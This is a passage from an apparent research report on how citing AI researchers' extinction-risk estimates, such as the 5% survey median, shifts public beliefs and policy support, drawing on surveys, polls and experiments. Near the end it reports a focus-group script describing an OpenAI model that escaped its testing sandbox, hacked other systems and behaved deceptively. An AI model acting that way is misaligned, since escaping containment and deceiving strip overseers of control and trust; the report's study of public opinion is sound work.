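| 11% | 9.2% | 12.6% |
| 24% | 18.3% | 21.7% |

The 5% figure raises only the lowest of the three estimates. The average falls from 12% to 9.9%, so a researcher who looked only at averages would conclude that the message had reassured people, even though it more than doubled one person's estimate. Reporting the mean instead raises the middle estimate as well.

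The value of 0.3 is only illustrative. In the nearest measurement, Orchinik and colleagues found that belief moved 0.24 points per point of consensus, but that was a response to the share of scientists who agree, not to a probability. The weight probably also differs between people. If people with high priors gave the experts a weight of only 0.1, perhaps because they distrusted a reassuring figure, the three estimates would average 11.6% after people heard the median, still slightly lower than before.

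The formula also assumes that people had not already taken expert opinion into account. Someone who puts the risk at 24% may have done so while believing that most researchers put it at 1%. To that person, 5% is news that researchers are more worried than expected, and it should raise their estimate. If their prior already gave a weight of 0.3 to what they thought experts believed, the right formula is:

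change in belief = w × (expert estimate − what the person thought the experts' estimate was)

This person's estimate would rise by 0.3 × (5 − 1) = 1.2 points, to 25.2%. Someone with the same prior who had expected researchers to say 20% would lower their estimate by 4.5 points, to 19.5%. The first formula suits people who have never considered what experts think, and the second suits people who have. An experiment on AI should therefore ask participants beforehand for their own estimate and their guess of the experts' estimate, since either could determine whether their estimate rises or falls.

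### Whether people find any chance of extinction intolerable

Campaigners can reply that lower estimates don't matter, because a 5% chance of extinction is intolerable and people will demand action once they learn that experts take it seriously. Axios makes a similar argument about figures of 10% to 20%. It points out that almost nobody would accept such a risk from a plane, a drug or a nuclear reactor, and that people outside AI companies increasingly take the figures as a safety warning. Coxon's post had over 110 million views, but its readers also learned that an insider had resigned in protest, so it can't show how people respond to a number alone.

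If people demand action whenever their own estimate of the risk exceeds some threshold, the message's effect depends on where that threshold is. Under the weighted average, hearing 5% moves everyone's estimate towards 5%. If the threshold is 2%, the message can gain supporters, such as the person who goes from 1% to 2.2%, but it cannot lose any. If the threshold is 30%, the message can lose supporters, such as a person who falls from 40% to 29.5%, but it cannot gain any. In general, the message can only increase support for policies that people would accept at a risk below 5%, and can only reduce support for policies that require a higher one.

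The limit seems to depend on how much people have to give up. *Beliefs about the end of humanity* (Coleman, Caviola et al., 2024) reports five studies with 2,147 people in the United States and China. Participants thought that preventing human extinction deserved far more resources than it gets. The median American put the chance of extinction this century, from any cause, at 5%, but people said it would have to be around 30% before prevention became society's highest priority. Many Americans therefore already estimate the risk at 5% without treating it as an emergency. They may react more strongly to a figure that comes from experts and concerns AI alone, but the researchers' arguments hardly changed participants' views on the importance of preventing extinction.

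A smaller survey suggests that a drop in people's estimates would reduce policy support only slightly. *Public Opinion about Existential Risk* reports a 2018 survey of 395 Americans. Their estimates of the chance of extinction within 100 years had a median of 5% and a mean of 16%, and correlated only weakly (0.18) with how much they wanted the government to prioritise preventing it. If everyone surveyed gave a weight of 0.3 to an expert estimate of 5%, the mean would fall by 3.3 points, or 0.14 standard deviations. Even if the whole correlation were causal, the desired priority would fall by only 0.14 × 0.18, a d of about 0.03. The weak correlation also suggests that campaigners would gain little support by raising people's estimates.

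These estimates may not be settled beliefs. Many participants said they rarely or never thought about extinction, although most said they were fairly confident in their answers. According to the survey report, researcher Spencer Greenberg had earlier asked two samples of more than 200 people an identically worded question about extinction within 50 years. The median answer was 1% in one sample and 0.00001% in the other.

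### How people read small probabilities of disaster

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein gives a reason why support could rise even as estimates fall. In *Probability Neglect* (2002), he argues that people who feel strong emotions focus on how bad an outcome would be and give too little weight to how likely it is, so they may demand regulation of a very unlikely danger. If extinction provokes such emotions, people might react to a 5% risk much as they would to a 20% risk.

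Sunstein relied partly on experiments by Yuval Rottenstreich and Christopher Hsee, which suggested that probabilities matter less when outcomes are emotional. Many Labs 2, a large replication project, failed to reproduce one of these results and found a very small difference in the opposite direction, according to FORRT's online replication entry *Money, Kisses, and Electric Shocks*. This makes that part of the evidence for Sunstein's theory weaker than it seemed in 2002, but the test was about attractive outcomes, so it does not show that people pay attention to probability when they are afraid.

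Sunstein adds that people who neglect probability may also treat a real risk as if it did not exist. Experiments with real money have found both reactions. In *Insurance for Low-Probability Hazards* (1993), McClelland, Schulze and Coursey let people bid for insurance against losing $4. The average bid was close to the expected loss except when the chance of losing was 1%, the lowest they tested. The expected loss was then 4 cents, but some people bid nothing and others bid far more than 4 cents. McClelland and colleagues then raised the possible loss to $40 and found a similar split, which persisted through 50 rounds.

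Schade, Kunreuther and Koellinger (2012) found the same division with larger sums and very small probabilities. How much people would pay for insurance depended much more on how worried they were than on how likely they thought the loss was. When the probability was ambiguous instead of exact, more people were willing to pay, and those who were offered more. This gives campaigners some reason to report the range of expert estimates, even though disagreement among experts tends to weaken belief.

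If people reacted to an AI message as they did in these experiments, some would dismiss it and others would become alarmed. Average policy support could then stay the same while opinions moved further apart. But losing $40 is very different from human extinction, and the experiments found a split at probabilities well below 5%.

A comparison may help people decide whether 5% is large. Kunreuther, Novemsky and Kahneman (2001), in *Making Low Probabilities Useful*, told people the chance of a serious accident at a chemical plant and compared it with other dangers, such as dying in a car crash. They concluded that people need fairly rich context to distinguish one low probability from another. The aeroplane comparison provides context for AI risk, but it also steers the reader towards refusing the risk, because a passenger loses little by not boarding, whereas halting AI development would mean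 giving up whatever benefits it might bring.

Support for a policy may depend more on whether people think it would work than on how likely they think the catastrophe is. In *People make suboptimal decisions about existential risks*, Elga, Zhu and Griffiths (2025) asked people to divide an imaginary $100 million among projects to prevent three different catastrophes. Participants knew how likely each catastrophe was and how far the money would reduce its probability. Humanity survives only if it avoids all three, so the best division depends on both the probabilities and the reductions. People responded fairly well to how much good the money would do, but far too little to how likely each catastrophe was. Because they had to spend the whole budget, the experiment does not show whether they would have supported spending it at all.

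Researchers could test the campaigners' reply by telling one group the experts' median estimate of 5%, another group the mean of 16.2%, and a third group nothing. If people find any expert-endorsed chance of extinction intolerable, support for AI regulation should rise by about the same amount in the first two groups, even if people's own estimates fall in one and rise in the other. If support depends on people's own estimates, as the gateway belief model implies, it should rise more among those who hear 16.2%.

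## What surveys show about AI researchers' views and the public's starting beliefs

A campaigner could truthfully quote some results from surveys of AI researchers that sound alarming and others that sound reassuring. How people respond will depend on what they already believe about the risk and what they assume experts believe.

### The 2023 survey behind the 5% figure

The median of 5% comes from a survey that AI Impacts, an organisation that studies the future of AI, carried out in October 2023. As *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) describes, 2,778 researchers who had published in leading AI journals or conferences took part. Each answered one of three randomly assigned questions about the chance of extinction or similarly severe disempowerment:

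| Cause and period | Respondents | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Future AI advances, no time limit | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% |
| Future AI advances, within 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% |
| Human inability to control advanced AI, no time limit | 661 | 10% | 19.4% |

The means are two to three times the medians because a minority of researchers gave very high answers. On the question with 1,321 respondents, the middle half of the answers spanned 19 percentage points, so at least a quarter of the researchers put the risk at 19% or more. Kauk (2026) calculated in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* that the middle 90% of the answers ran from 0% to 70%.

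The researchers' answers also depended on the wording. The median estimate was higher among researchers asked only about extinction from losing control of AI than among those asked about extinction from AI advances in general, even though the first risk is part of the second and so cannot be more likely.

A climate-style message would report the share of researchers who hold a view. Depending on the question, between 41% and 51% of researchers put the risk at 10% or higher. That share is striking for such a severe outcome, but it means researchers are split roughly evenly on whether the risk is that high.

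The researchers also divided 100% probability among five possible long-run outcomes of AI that outperforms humans, from extremely good to extremely bad. Most (68%) thought good outcomes were more likely than bad ones, and most (58%) also gave at least a 5% chance to an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction. An AI company could cite the first figure, and a campaigner warning of extinction could cite the second.

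Only 15% of the researchers contacted took part, and worried researchers might have been more likely to reply. AI Impacts argues in its methods *FAQ* that such a bias did not produce the 5% median. The invitation did not mention risk, participants were paid, and researchers who had thought little about the social effects of smarter-than-human machines also gave a median of 5%.

That answers the charge that activists inflated the figure. But if people who have barely considered the question give the same number as everyone else, some of them may be using 5% to mean "unlikely but possible". The figure is therefore better evidence that many AI researchers take the risk seriously than of how large the risk is.

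The survey is also three years old, and AI has advanced rapidly since. In October 2025, AI Impacts said the results of a 2024 survey were coming soon, but it does not appear to have published them by early December 2026. Kauk was still using the 2023 answers for comparison in November 2026. A truthful message would therefore have to say that the answers date from 2023.

### Newer estimates

In May and June 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how to make predictions more accurate, asked a panel of AI experts how likely it is that, by 2100, AI will cause a catastrophe in which more than 10% of the world's population dies within five years. *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports median estimates of 2% if AI progress is slow and 10% if it is rapid. In the slow scenario, AI remains a capable assistant, while in the rapid one it matches or surpasses the best humans at mental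 and physical tasks.

Both figures include a catastrophe that killed a tenth of humanity but exclude permanent disempowerment without mass deaths, so neither is an estimate of extinction. The message "experts see a 10% chance of catastrophe" would also be misleading unless it named the scenario, because the same experts gave 2% under different assumptions.

A group selected for its concern about the subject gave much higher estimates. In February 2026, 59 leaders and prominent thinkers in AI safety and related fields, attending a conference on existential risk, estimated the chance of human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100. Their median answer was 25% and their mean 34%, with answers ranging from 5% to 95%. The question covered every cause, not only AI. One participant put extinction below 10% but saw a significant chance of disempowerment, so a campaigner who called the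 25% a "chance of extinction" would misreport at least some of the answers.

These people know the arguments about extinction better than most AI researchers do. They also chose to work on the problem, often because they already thought the risk was high. Both facts affect how much their estimate should count, but an audience told only that they are "AI experts" would not learn that many were already worried when they chose this work.

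Individual researchers have gone further. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) collects estimates from the public argument that followed Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic. Geoffrey Irving, formerly of Google DeepMind and OpenAI, put the risk of extinction at about 50%, but gave no time period in the interview cited. Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly put it at 70% within three years if governments do not regulate AI and companies do not coordinate a slowdown. People who repeat the number can easily leave out such conditions.

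### How the question produces opposite headlines

A University College London survey seems to contradict these warnings. In *What are AI researchers worried about?*, O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) analysed answers collected in June and July 2024 from 4,260 people who had published AI papers. Asked the open-ended question "What one thing most worries you about AI?", about 3% named existential risk. Karanam, who sorted most of the answers, calls this a corrective to media hype in a summary titled *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*

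Although only 3% of researchers named extinction as their greatest worry, the other 97% may still take it seriously. Someone who expects AI to put millions out of work and also sees a 5% chance of extinction could reasonably name unemployment. Answers were also spread over about 50 categories, and even the most common, malicious use, accounted for only 10.6%. Alignment and control, meaning whether AI systems will act on human values and remain under human control, accounted for 4.0% of answers, and disempowerment for 1.0%. Together with existential risk, these make up at most 8.4% of answers, since some answers fell into more than one category.

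Experts' answers vary widely even when they can choose several risks. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a study of 272 experts, in which participants picked the three risks out of 24 that most concerned them for 2025 to 2030. The most popular choice, weapons and cyberattacks, received votes from 26.8%. The nearly three-quarters who didn't choose it may still be concerned about AI-assisted weapons, and likewise the 3% figure for extinction doesn't show that the other experts dismiss that risk.

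The teams that ran the two largest surveys criticise each other's methods. O'Donovan and colleagues, who ran the London survey, object that asking AI researchers for a probability treats them as if they had special knowledge of the future. They also point out that AI Impacts, which ran the 2023 survey, focuses on existential risk. AI Impacts replies that the London survey had a response rate of 4%, compared with 15% for its own. O'Donovan and colleagues report 7.6%, but that counts everyone who started the questionnaire. The 4,260 people in the analysis were 4.3% of the 99,516 invited. The lower rate leaves more room for bias, although a survey with a 15% response rate could be biased too.

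Better sampling would probably not reconcile the conflicting headlines, because the surveys asked about different things. Even the same people can give answers that support opposite headlines. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* reports that 77% of 111 AI experts agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, while 43% agreed that such risks are generally overstated. These figures add up to 120%, so at least 20% of the experts must have agreed with both statements.

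AI researchers may have become more supportive of slowing AI development. In the 2023 survey, 35% thought slower AI progress would be best for humanity's future, 38% preferred faster progress, and the rest preferred the current speed. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) describes a new survey in which more than half of AI researchers favoured slowing or stopping the development of frontier AI, the most advanced systems. Events since 2023 may have changed researchers' minds, but the surveys' different questions and participants could also explain the difference.

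All of the following statements are truthful, if the communicator gives the year and says who took part:

| Possible message | Source | Likely impression |
|---|---|---|
| Half of AI researchers put the chance of extinction or severe disempowerment at 5% or more | *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* | Depends on what the reader expected |
| 70% think society should give AI safety research higher priority | *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* | Concern |
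| 77% think technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* | Concern |
| 43% think catastrophic risks are overstated | *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* | Reassurance |
| 3% name existential risk as their greatest worry | O’Donovan and colleagues | Reassurance |
| More than half favour slowing or stopping frontier AI development | Sandle | Concern |

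The 70% and 77% statements come closest to the climate message because they report a clear majority, but their claims are weaker than "climate change is happening". A researcher who puts the risk of extinction at 0.1% could agree with both, and the survey's definition of safety research included work on making AI systems easier to understand. These messages might increase support for research funding without changing anyone's estimate of extinction risk.

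### Why a general message could lower concern

Messages about what AI experts think of AI in general would probably reassure people, because experts are more optimistic than the public. The Pew Research Center found this in a 2025 comparison of American adults with 1,013 AI experts, and so did O'Donovan and colleagues. In their survey, 87% of researchers thought that AI's benefits outweigh or balance its risks, compared with 57% of the British public in an official 2023 survey. Among researchers, 9% thought the risks were greater, compared with 28% of the public. The comparison is rough because the researchers came from 92 countries, but O'Donovan and colleagues found no substantial differences between British researchers and the rest on major issues.

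Despite this optimism, many experts also see serious danger. O'Donovan and colleagues also describe a survey by Bao and colleagues, in which 41% of AI scientists were ambivalent, meaning that they saw both high risks and high benefits, compared with 21% of the public. A message that reported only experts' overall attitude would leave out their concern about the risks, which is what a campaigner wants people to hear.

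Experts are more pessimistic than the public about at least one danger from AI. The Forecasting Research Institute asked how likely AI is to cause an event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by the end of 2050. The median expert said 62%, and the median member of the public said 35%. Superforecasters, people with an outstanding record of predicting events, said 70%.

This may be the most promising expert estimate for a campaign. It is well above the typical person's, so hearing it should raise most people's estimates if they give experts any weight. It also puts the chance of a serious accident or attack above 50%, which readers cannot easily mistake for reassurance. But an event with 50 deaths is very different from extinction, and a message about it might build support for safety rules on power grids without making anyone more worried about human survival.

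Campaigners could also report agreement on policy, without mentioning extinction. Pew found that experts and the public both wanted more regulation, despite their different outlooks on AI. But people who already want regulation would learn only that experts agree with them.

### What the public already believes

Whether a figure of 5% raises or lowers people's estimates depends partly on how many of them start above it. Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, found a mean estimate of 26% when it asked Americans in 2023 about the risk of extinction from AI. The mean alone doesn't show how many people gave answers above 5%, but it does set a minimum. The share above 5% would be smallest if all those people had answered 100% and everyone else had answered exactly 5%. It would then be:

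(26 − 5) / (100 − 5) = 22%

Real answers are less extreme, so the true share must be higher. A poll that didn't ask respondents for percentages suggests it could exceed half. SmarterArticles' *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026) reports that 53% of 1,770 American adults surveyed by YouGov for Yahoo News in October 2025 called it somewhat or very likely that AI would destroy humanity. Most people would presumably not call a 5% chance "somewhat likely", though some might when the outcome is so terrible.

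Other surveys suggest lower starting beliefs. In the 2018 survey of 395 Americans and in the studies by Coleman and colleagues, the median estimate of extinction risk from any cause was 5%, so about half of the participants put the risk from all causes, including AI, at 5% or lower. Those surveys are older or asked a broader question, and public concern about AI may have grown since. The 5% figure would probably be lower than the estimates of a large share of Americans, perhaps most, and higher than those of many others.

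The people most likely to attend to a message about AI may start with even higher estimates. Before the Harvard event described in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, the audience chose from ranges of probability, and the median answer was 40 to 60%. These people had decided to come to a discussion of AI and existential risk, so they do not represent the public. But a campaign that reaches mainly interested people would have a similar audience, almost all of whom would find 5% lower than they expected.

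The way researchers ask about AI risk can change the answers. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* cites a study by Karger and colleagues (2023), in which college graduates' estimates of existential risk from AI differed by a factor of nearly a million depending on the question's format. A factor of a million is the difference between 5% and 1 in 20 million. The estimates were much lower when the researchers gave examples of the odds of rare events.

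This difference could reverse a message's apparent effect. If participants type a percentage, many will start above 5%, and hearing the experts' figure may lower their estimates. If they first see the odds of several rare events, nearly everyone may start far below 5%, and the same message may appear to raise concern. Researchers who used only one format could not tell whether the message had changed people's beliefs about AI or their understanding of the scale.

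Answers in words have a similar problem. Taken literally, the YouGov answers imply that most Americans think AI will probably destroy humanity, which is hard to reconcile with the typical member of the public giving only a 35% chance of an AI disaster with 50 deaths by 2050. The surveys had different respondents and the YouGov question, as reported, had no deadline, so the results do not strictly contradict each other. Still, many who call the end of humanity "somewhat likely" may be expressing unease rather than a probability they would defend.

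Polls from September 2026 also show widespread concern. The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) reports that about two-thirds of respondents in one poll saw at least a moderate risk. *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI* (Landymore, 2026) reports that most Americans in a Politico poll believed AI could destroy humanity. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* found that most Americans worry about AI models acting on their own to harm people. These polls came soon after Coxon's resignation and the warnings that followed it, so the results may partly reflect a few weeks of unusual news coverage.

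Support for action is already high too. *Multiple Polls Find Most Americans Think AI is Moving Too Fast* (Hendrix, 2026) lists five national polls from 2026 in which 55% to 77% of adults said that AI is moving too fast or should slow down. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports that eight in ten want the US government to prioritise keeping AI under human control. That leaves little room for a message to increase support for such broad goals, a problem Kahan noticed in the 2015 climate experiment. There is more room to increase support for specific policies such as a ban, since the CBS poll found that Americans want to slow AI development but not stop it.

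Party politics could become an obstacle. Democrats were more concerned about AI than Republicans in the polls that reported results by party, and the Trump administration has rejected calls for a slowdown. But Hendrix found that majorities of both parties were worried in most of these polls, so the partisan divide is not yet like the one over climate change.

### What people think AI experts believe

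None of these surveys asked people what they think AI experts believe, so they can't measure a consensus gap, which is the difference between what experts believe and what the public thinks they believe. They show only that the two groups' own estimates differ. Someone who puts the risk at 26% may know that the median researcher said 5% and disagree. The first step of the gateway belief model is to correct misperceptions of expert opinion, but nobody knows whether people have such a misperception here, or whether they think experts' estimates are higher or lower than they are.

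The public could underestimate or overestimate how many AI researchers worry about extinction. AI Impacts argues that people have often assumed that nobody who works in AI worries about it. O'Donovan and colleagues think a few powerful voices dominate the public debate and exaggerate both promises and threats. People who know AI researchers mainly through those voices may think most researchers expect a catastrophe.

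Chatbots may also shape what people think experts believe. Kauk put the question from the 2023 survey to 241 language models, the kind of AI system behind chatbots. Their median answer was 10%, and the middle 90% of models answered between 3.5% and 15.8%, a far narrower range than the researchers' 0% to 70%. About 18% of the models' explanations referred to surveys, experts, forecasters or similar sources. Kauk warns that AI systems may convey a consensus that does not exist among humans. Someone who asked three chatbots could conclude that experts agree on about 10%, and then find the survey's 5% reassuring. Kauk did not study users, so it is unknown how many people draw that conclusion.

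A survey could measure the gap by asking people to guess both the median estimate and the share of AI researchers who put the risk at 10% or higher. The second question resembles the one in climate studies, but people who have no idea often guess 50%, as many Czechs did about their doctors. That guess is badly wrong for climate change, so a message can correct it. The true share for AI is between 41% and 51%, so people who guessed 50% would learn nothing from a message reporting it, even though they had only guessed.

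### Whether people trust AI scientists

People also have to trust the experts for their estimates to matter. The Annenberg Public Policy Center at the University of Pennsylvania found that Americans view AI scientists less favourably than climate scientists, chiefly because they doubt AI scientists' prudence, meaning how careful they are about the consequences of their work. People can have this doubt and still think that AI scientists are clever and know their subject.

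A reputation for recklessness should make experts less convincing when they reassure people. It could make them more convincing when they warn, because people do not expect reckless experts to raise the alarm over nothing. Suppose a cautious expert warns 90% of the time when a danger is real and 50% of the time when it is not, while a reckless expert warns 40% and 10% of the time. Someone who thinks the danger is as likely to be real as not should then believe in it as follows:

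| Expert's reputation | Belief after a warning | Belief after no warning |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 64% | 17% |
| Reckless | 80% | 40% |

These invented numbers illustrate why low trust in AI scientists' prudence need not weaken a warning. Low trust might even help with the 5% figure, because someone who thinks AI researchers underestimate danger could conclude that the real risk is higher than 5%, instead of lowering their own estimate towards it.

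The advantage disappears if people think the experts have another reason to warn. Those who dismissed Evan Hubinger's estimate as "fear marketing" believed that an AI company would say such things whether or not the danger was real, so the estimate gave them no evidence of danger. People have less reason to suspect researchers outside the industry of this. In the London survey, 77% of participants worked at universities or research organisations, and a campaigner could truthfully say so in the message.

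The closest experimental evidence is Suldovsky and Akin's finding that a reassuring consensus message about genetically engineered crops backfired among people with little trust in industry scientists. This fits the idea that distrusted experts are poor at calming people, but it does not show that the same people would believe those experts' warnings.

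## Experiments that tell people what AI experts think

Surveys show what AI researchers and the public believe, but not whether hearing the researchers' views changes anyone's mind. Few experiments have tested this, and most of them concern jobs, the environment or AI's benefits. As of early December 2026, no experiment appears to have told a randomly chosen group what AI researchers think about extinction and then measured what people thought experts believed, what they believed themselves and which policies they supported, though an informal poll from 2024 comes closest.

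### A poll that compared arguments for AI risk

Katja Grace, the lead researcher at AI Impacts, and Nathan Young wrote short summaries of ten arguments that AI could cause human extinction or drastically reduce humanity's influence over the future. They tested the arguments on Americans recruited through the online service Positly. AI Impacts' *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument* describes four rounds of testing with about 570 people, 500 of them in the main round.

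Participants first estimated how likely very advanced AI would be to cause extinction or substantial disempowerment if humanity developed it. Each then read one of eleven texts, rated how compelling it was from 1 to 5, and gave a second estimate. Ten texts presented the real arguments. The eleventh, a control, had the same introduction about AI threatening humanity but argued only that AI might contribute a lot to music production.

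The expert-opinion argument begins with a list of the people best placed to judge the risk, including AI researchers, forecasting experts and specialists in AI risk. In AI Impacts' *List of arguments that AI poses an existential risk*, the next step is that median members of these groups "frequently put substantial credence (e.g. 5%)" on extinction or similar disempowerment. Grace and Young (2024) gave the range as "0.4% to 5%" in an earlier version, in *Ten arguments that AI is an existential risk*. A reader who discussed the poll quoted the 5% version, but participants may have seen either.

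In the main round, 20% of participants raised their estimates, 15% lowered them and 65% gave the same answer twice. The real arguments raised estimates by 1.3 points on average, from an overall starting mean of 24% and median of 11%. This rise is uncertain, because if people who changed their answers were equally likely to go up or down, a split at least as uneven as 20% to 15% would occur about 6% of the time.

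The expert-opinion argument did worst of the eleven texts at raising estimates. The music text came third from last, ahead of expert opinion and one other real argument. The most successful arguments were about familiar human processes getting out of control, such as AI speeding up the invention of dangerous technologies. Grace found the expert-opinion result interesting because people constantly cite expert opinion in public to justify concern about extinction.

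The poll tests part of the second link in the gateway belief model, from expert opinion to personal belief. Grace and Young did not ask participants how worried they were, which policies they supported or what they thought experts believed.

### Whether people moved towards 5%

The expert-opinion argument may have done badly because it gave people a low number to move towards. A reader of AI Impacts' blog suggested that people first state a higher risk than they believe, then shift towards the experts' figure. More than half of the participants probably started above 5%, since the median was 11%. A figure of 5% could therefore lower the average even while raising some people's estimates, as in the weighted-average example.

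Surveys by Rethink Priorities suggest that the percentages people state may exceed their real beliefs. In April 2023, it estimated that 66% of US adults considered extinction from AI "not at all likely" when they chose from a list of verbal answers. When it asked for a percentage that June, the median answer was 15%, although the most common answer was about 1%. Few people can have changed their minds that much in two months. The June median also means that more than half of Americans give a figure above the experts' 5% when asked for a percentage.

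A participant could also fully accept the expert argument and still lower their estimate. Another reader of AI Impacts' blog pointed out that a 5% figure can only be meant to show that extinction is possible, not that it is likely. Someone who started at 30%, trusted the experts and moved to 20% would count against the argument in the poll, even though it had persuaded them.

The other explanation is chance. If Grace and Young divided the 500 people evenly, about 45 read each text. Only 35% of participants changed their estimates, so each text's rank depended on the answers of about 16 people. If these people typically moved by 15 points, the average change for each text would have a standard error, or typical chance variation, of about 1.3 points, which is as large as the average effect of the arguments. Among eleven texts, the largest downward error would average about 2.1 points. So even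 if every text raised estimates by 1.3 points, the one in last place would probably appear to lower them by almost a point.

Movement towards 5% would produce a similar result. Suppose 35% of the readers changed their estimates and gave the experts a weight of 0.3. The average would fall by:

0.35 × 0.3 × (24 − 5) = 2.0 points

With only 45 people, it is hard to tell a true fall of 2 points from an apparent fall of almost 1 point caused by chance.

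The expert opinion text's last place is some evidence for the first explanation. If all eleven texts worked equally well, it would come last 9% of the time. If it really lowered estimates by 2 points while the others raised them by 1.3, it would come last about 80% of the time. But the blog reader proposed this explanation after seeing the result, and other explanations would also account for it. For example, people may dislike being asked to defer to experts, whereas the other texts offer them a reason.

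The answer formats added more noise. Some participants typed a number, some moved a slider and others pressed a button for a range. Slider users changed their answers much more often in both directions, probably because it is hard to hit the same number twice. Grace and Young converted each button's range to roughly its geometric mean, so 5% to 25% became about 11%. Someone who moved from that button to the one for 1% to 5% would register a fall of about 9 points even if they had barely changed their mind. One participant rated an argument 4 out of 5 for being compelling and lowered their estimate from 26% to 0%. Grace calls the poll "small and scrappy" and warns that it involved no careful analysis or error checking.

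A larger experiment could test which explanation is right. Under the same assumptions, it would need about 320 people per group to reliably detect a difference of 2 points, seven times as many as read each text in the poll. It would also have to vary the estimate that participants read. Some could read the researchers' median of 5%, and others the median of 25% from the February 2026 conference on existential risk, with a clear description of who gave each answer. If people move towards the number they read, the 25% message should raise many estimates that the 5% message would lower. If people resent being asked to defer, neither message should persuade many of them.

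The answer may also have changed since 2024. Axios reports that millions of people learned of some researchers' higher estimates in September 2026. A figure of 5% may reassure someone who remembers those estimates more than it reassured a 2024 participant who had never heard an expert estimate.

### Counterarguments

In the first round of the poll, Grace and Young printed counterarguments under each argument. Of the 40 people whose results they report, 21 lowered their estimates, 7 raised them and 12 did not change them. When they removed the counterarguments in later rounds, estimates rose overall. They think the counterarguments caused the difference, but they did not randomly assign people to read the arguments with or without them.

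The counterargument to expert opinion was that most of these experts have no demonstrated skill at forecasting, and that none have shown they can predict speculative events more than five years ahead. This is a serious problem for a campaign because the objection is accurate and can be stated in one sentence. A campaigner could reply that nobody else has shown such skill either, so confident reassurance is equally hard to justify. A reader of the blog suggested testing such replies by printing one under each counterargument.

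### Named experts and company heads

Campaigners can avoid quoting a low figure by naming prominent people who are worried. In early June 2023, Rethink Priorities showed 2,407 US adults the May 2023 statement in which AI scientists called reducing extinction risk a global priority. It estimated that 59% of US adults agreed and 26% disagreed. Everyone saw the same text, so the poll does not show whether the signatories' reputations would persuade anyone. Rethink Priorities also warned that people may agree with the statement without supporting particular policies, or support those policies without agreeing with it.

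An older experiment, reported in Slate Star Codex's *AI Persuasion Experiment Results*, came closer to testing the influence of named authorities. The blogger Scott Alexander assigned about 3,000 of his readers to read one of five essays based on the last digit of their birth date, which works much like random assignment. Four essays were about AI risk, and the fifth was an unrelated control. One of the four, by Lyle Cantor, drew on authorities including the computer scientist Stuart Russell and the philosopher Nick Bostrom.

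Readers' concern about AI risk rose by an average of 0.5 points on a ten-point scale, and about two-thirds of the effect remained a month later. The four essays on AI did not differ significantly in how much they raised concern. Cantor's essay lost more of its effect over the month than the others, which Alexander attributed to chance. Cantor's essay was about a fifth as long as the others and differed in style, so the comparison is weak evidence about the effect of authority.

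One reader wrote that Cantor's essay had not convinced her because any field has enough important people that an outsider cannot tell whether a writer has picked only the worried ones. A survey largely answers this objection because it also includes researchers who are not worried. For AI, however, using a survey means citing the median of 5% again.

Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes two rounds of focus groups in July and August 2026 with conservative men, conservative women, liberal men and liberal women. Participants turned a dial as they listened to a message to record their reaction to each part. The first script cited warnings from Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, who run AI companies, as a reason to worry about catastrophic risks. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives did not.

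For the second round, Engagious replaced the three men with a story about an incident involving Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. An OpenAI model had escaped from its sandbox, a closed testing environment, then hacked others and behaved deceptively. Most participants had not heard about this, and many were horrified. Engagious concluded that the story had a sizeable persuasive effect because it made risks that had sounded like conjecture seem real.

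The change between the rounds may have had other causes. Engagious also added an admission to the script that AI risk sounds like science fiction, and replaced the claim that AI makes people dumber with the claim that it is dehumanising. Either change could have made the rest of the message more believable. The firm did not compare the two scripts in randomly assigned groups, and it does not report the number of participants or their ratings. Focus groups are usually too small to measure an average effect. The firm does not name a sponsor, so readers cannot judge whether the funder had an interest in the result.

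The groups also heard from company heads rather than independent researchers, and people may take company heads' warnings for marketing. Conservatives may have rejected these three men or their industry, and might respond differently to a survey of university researchers. The groups' responses are therefore better evidence against using these messengers than against citing expert opinion.

Engagious's finding on policy matters more for the last link of the gateway belief model. Participants in the first round supported six policies whether or not they worried about catastrophic risks. The policies included government testing of AI systems, mandatory reporting of worrying incidents and a "kill switch" for turning off AI in a crisis. Conservatives were more receptive to specific measures like these than to "more regulation". If larger samples gave the same result, campaigners could win support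 for such policies without first making people more worried about extinction.

### Expert forecasts of job losses

Randomised experiments on other AI topics give firmer evidence on whether expert warnings change policy support. In March 2024, the political scientists Anil Menon and Baobao Zhang tested forecasts of job losses on 2,440 US adults. According to UC Merced's *People Don't Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* (2025), experts in the messages predicted that AI and robotics could replace workers in many professions, from software engineers to nurses. Three groups read that this would happen by 2026, 2030 or 2060, and a control group received no date.

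According to the abstract of UC Merced's *Future Shock or Future Shrug?* (2025), the three forecasts together raised concern about unemployment caused by technology but did not change support for a universal basic income, limits on automation or funding for retraining. Forecasts of earlier job losses generally caused no more concern than forecasts of later ones.

The result fits the climate experiments, in which messages affected worry more than policy support. But the forecasts may still have had a small effect on policy support. If the four groups were equal in size, the comparison between the three forecasts and the control could reliably detect only effects of about d = 0.13 or larger, and the effect on policy support in the 2019 climate experiment was 0.09.

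Only the 2060 forecast significantly raised worry about job loss on its own. Menon and Zhang suggest that people may have found it more credible than a claim that the disruption was imminent. Extinction warnings with very short deadlines could also seem less credible. But the three forecasts may have had equal effects even though only one result was statistically significant, and the researchers did not test how credible people found each forecast.

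The experiment also cannot show how much the mention of experts contributed to readers' concern. No group read the same predictions without it, so the description of widespread job losses may have caused the concern by itself. To isolate the effect of expert opinion about extinction, researchers would need a control group that reads about the danger without being told what experts think.

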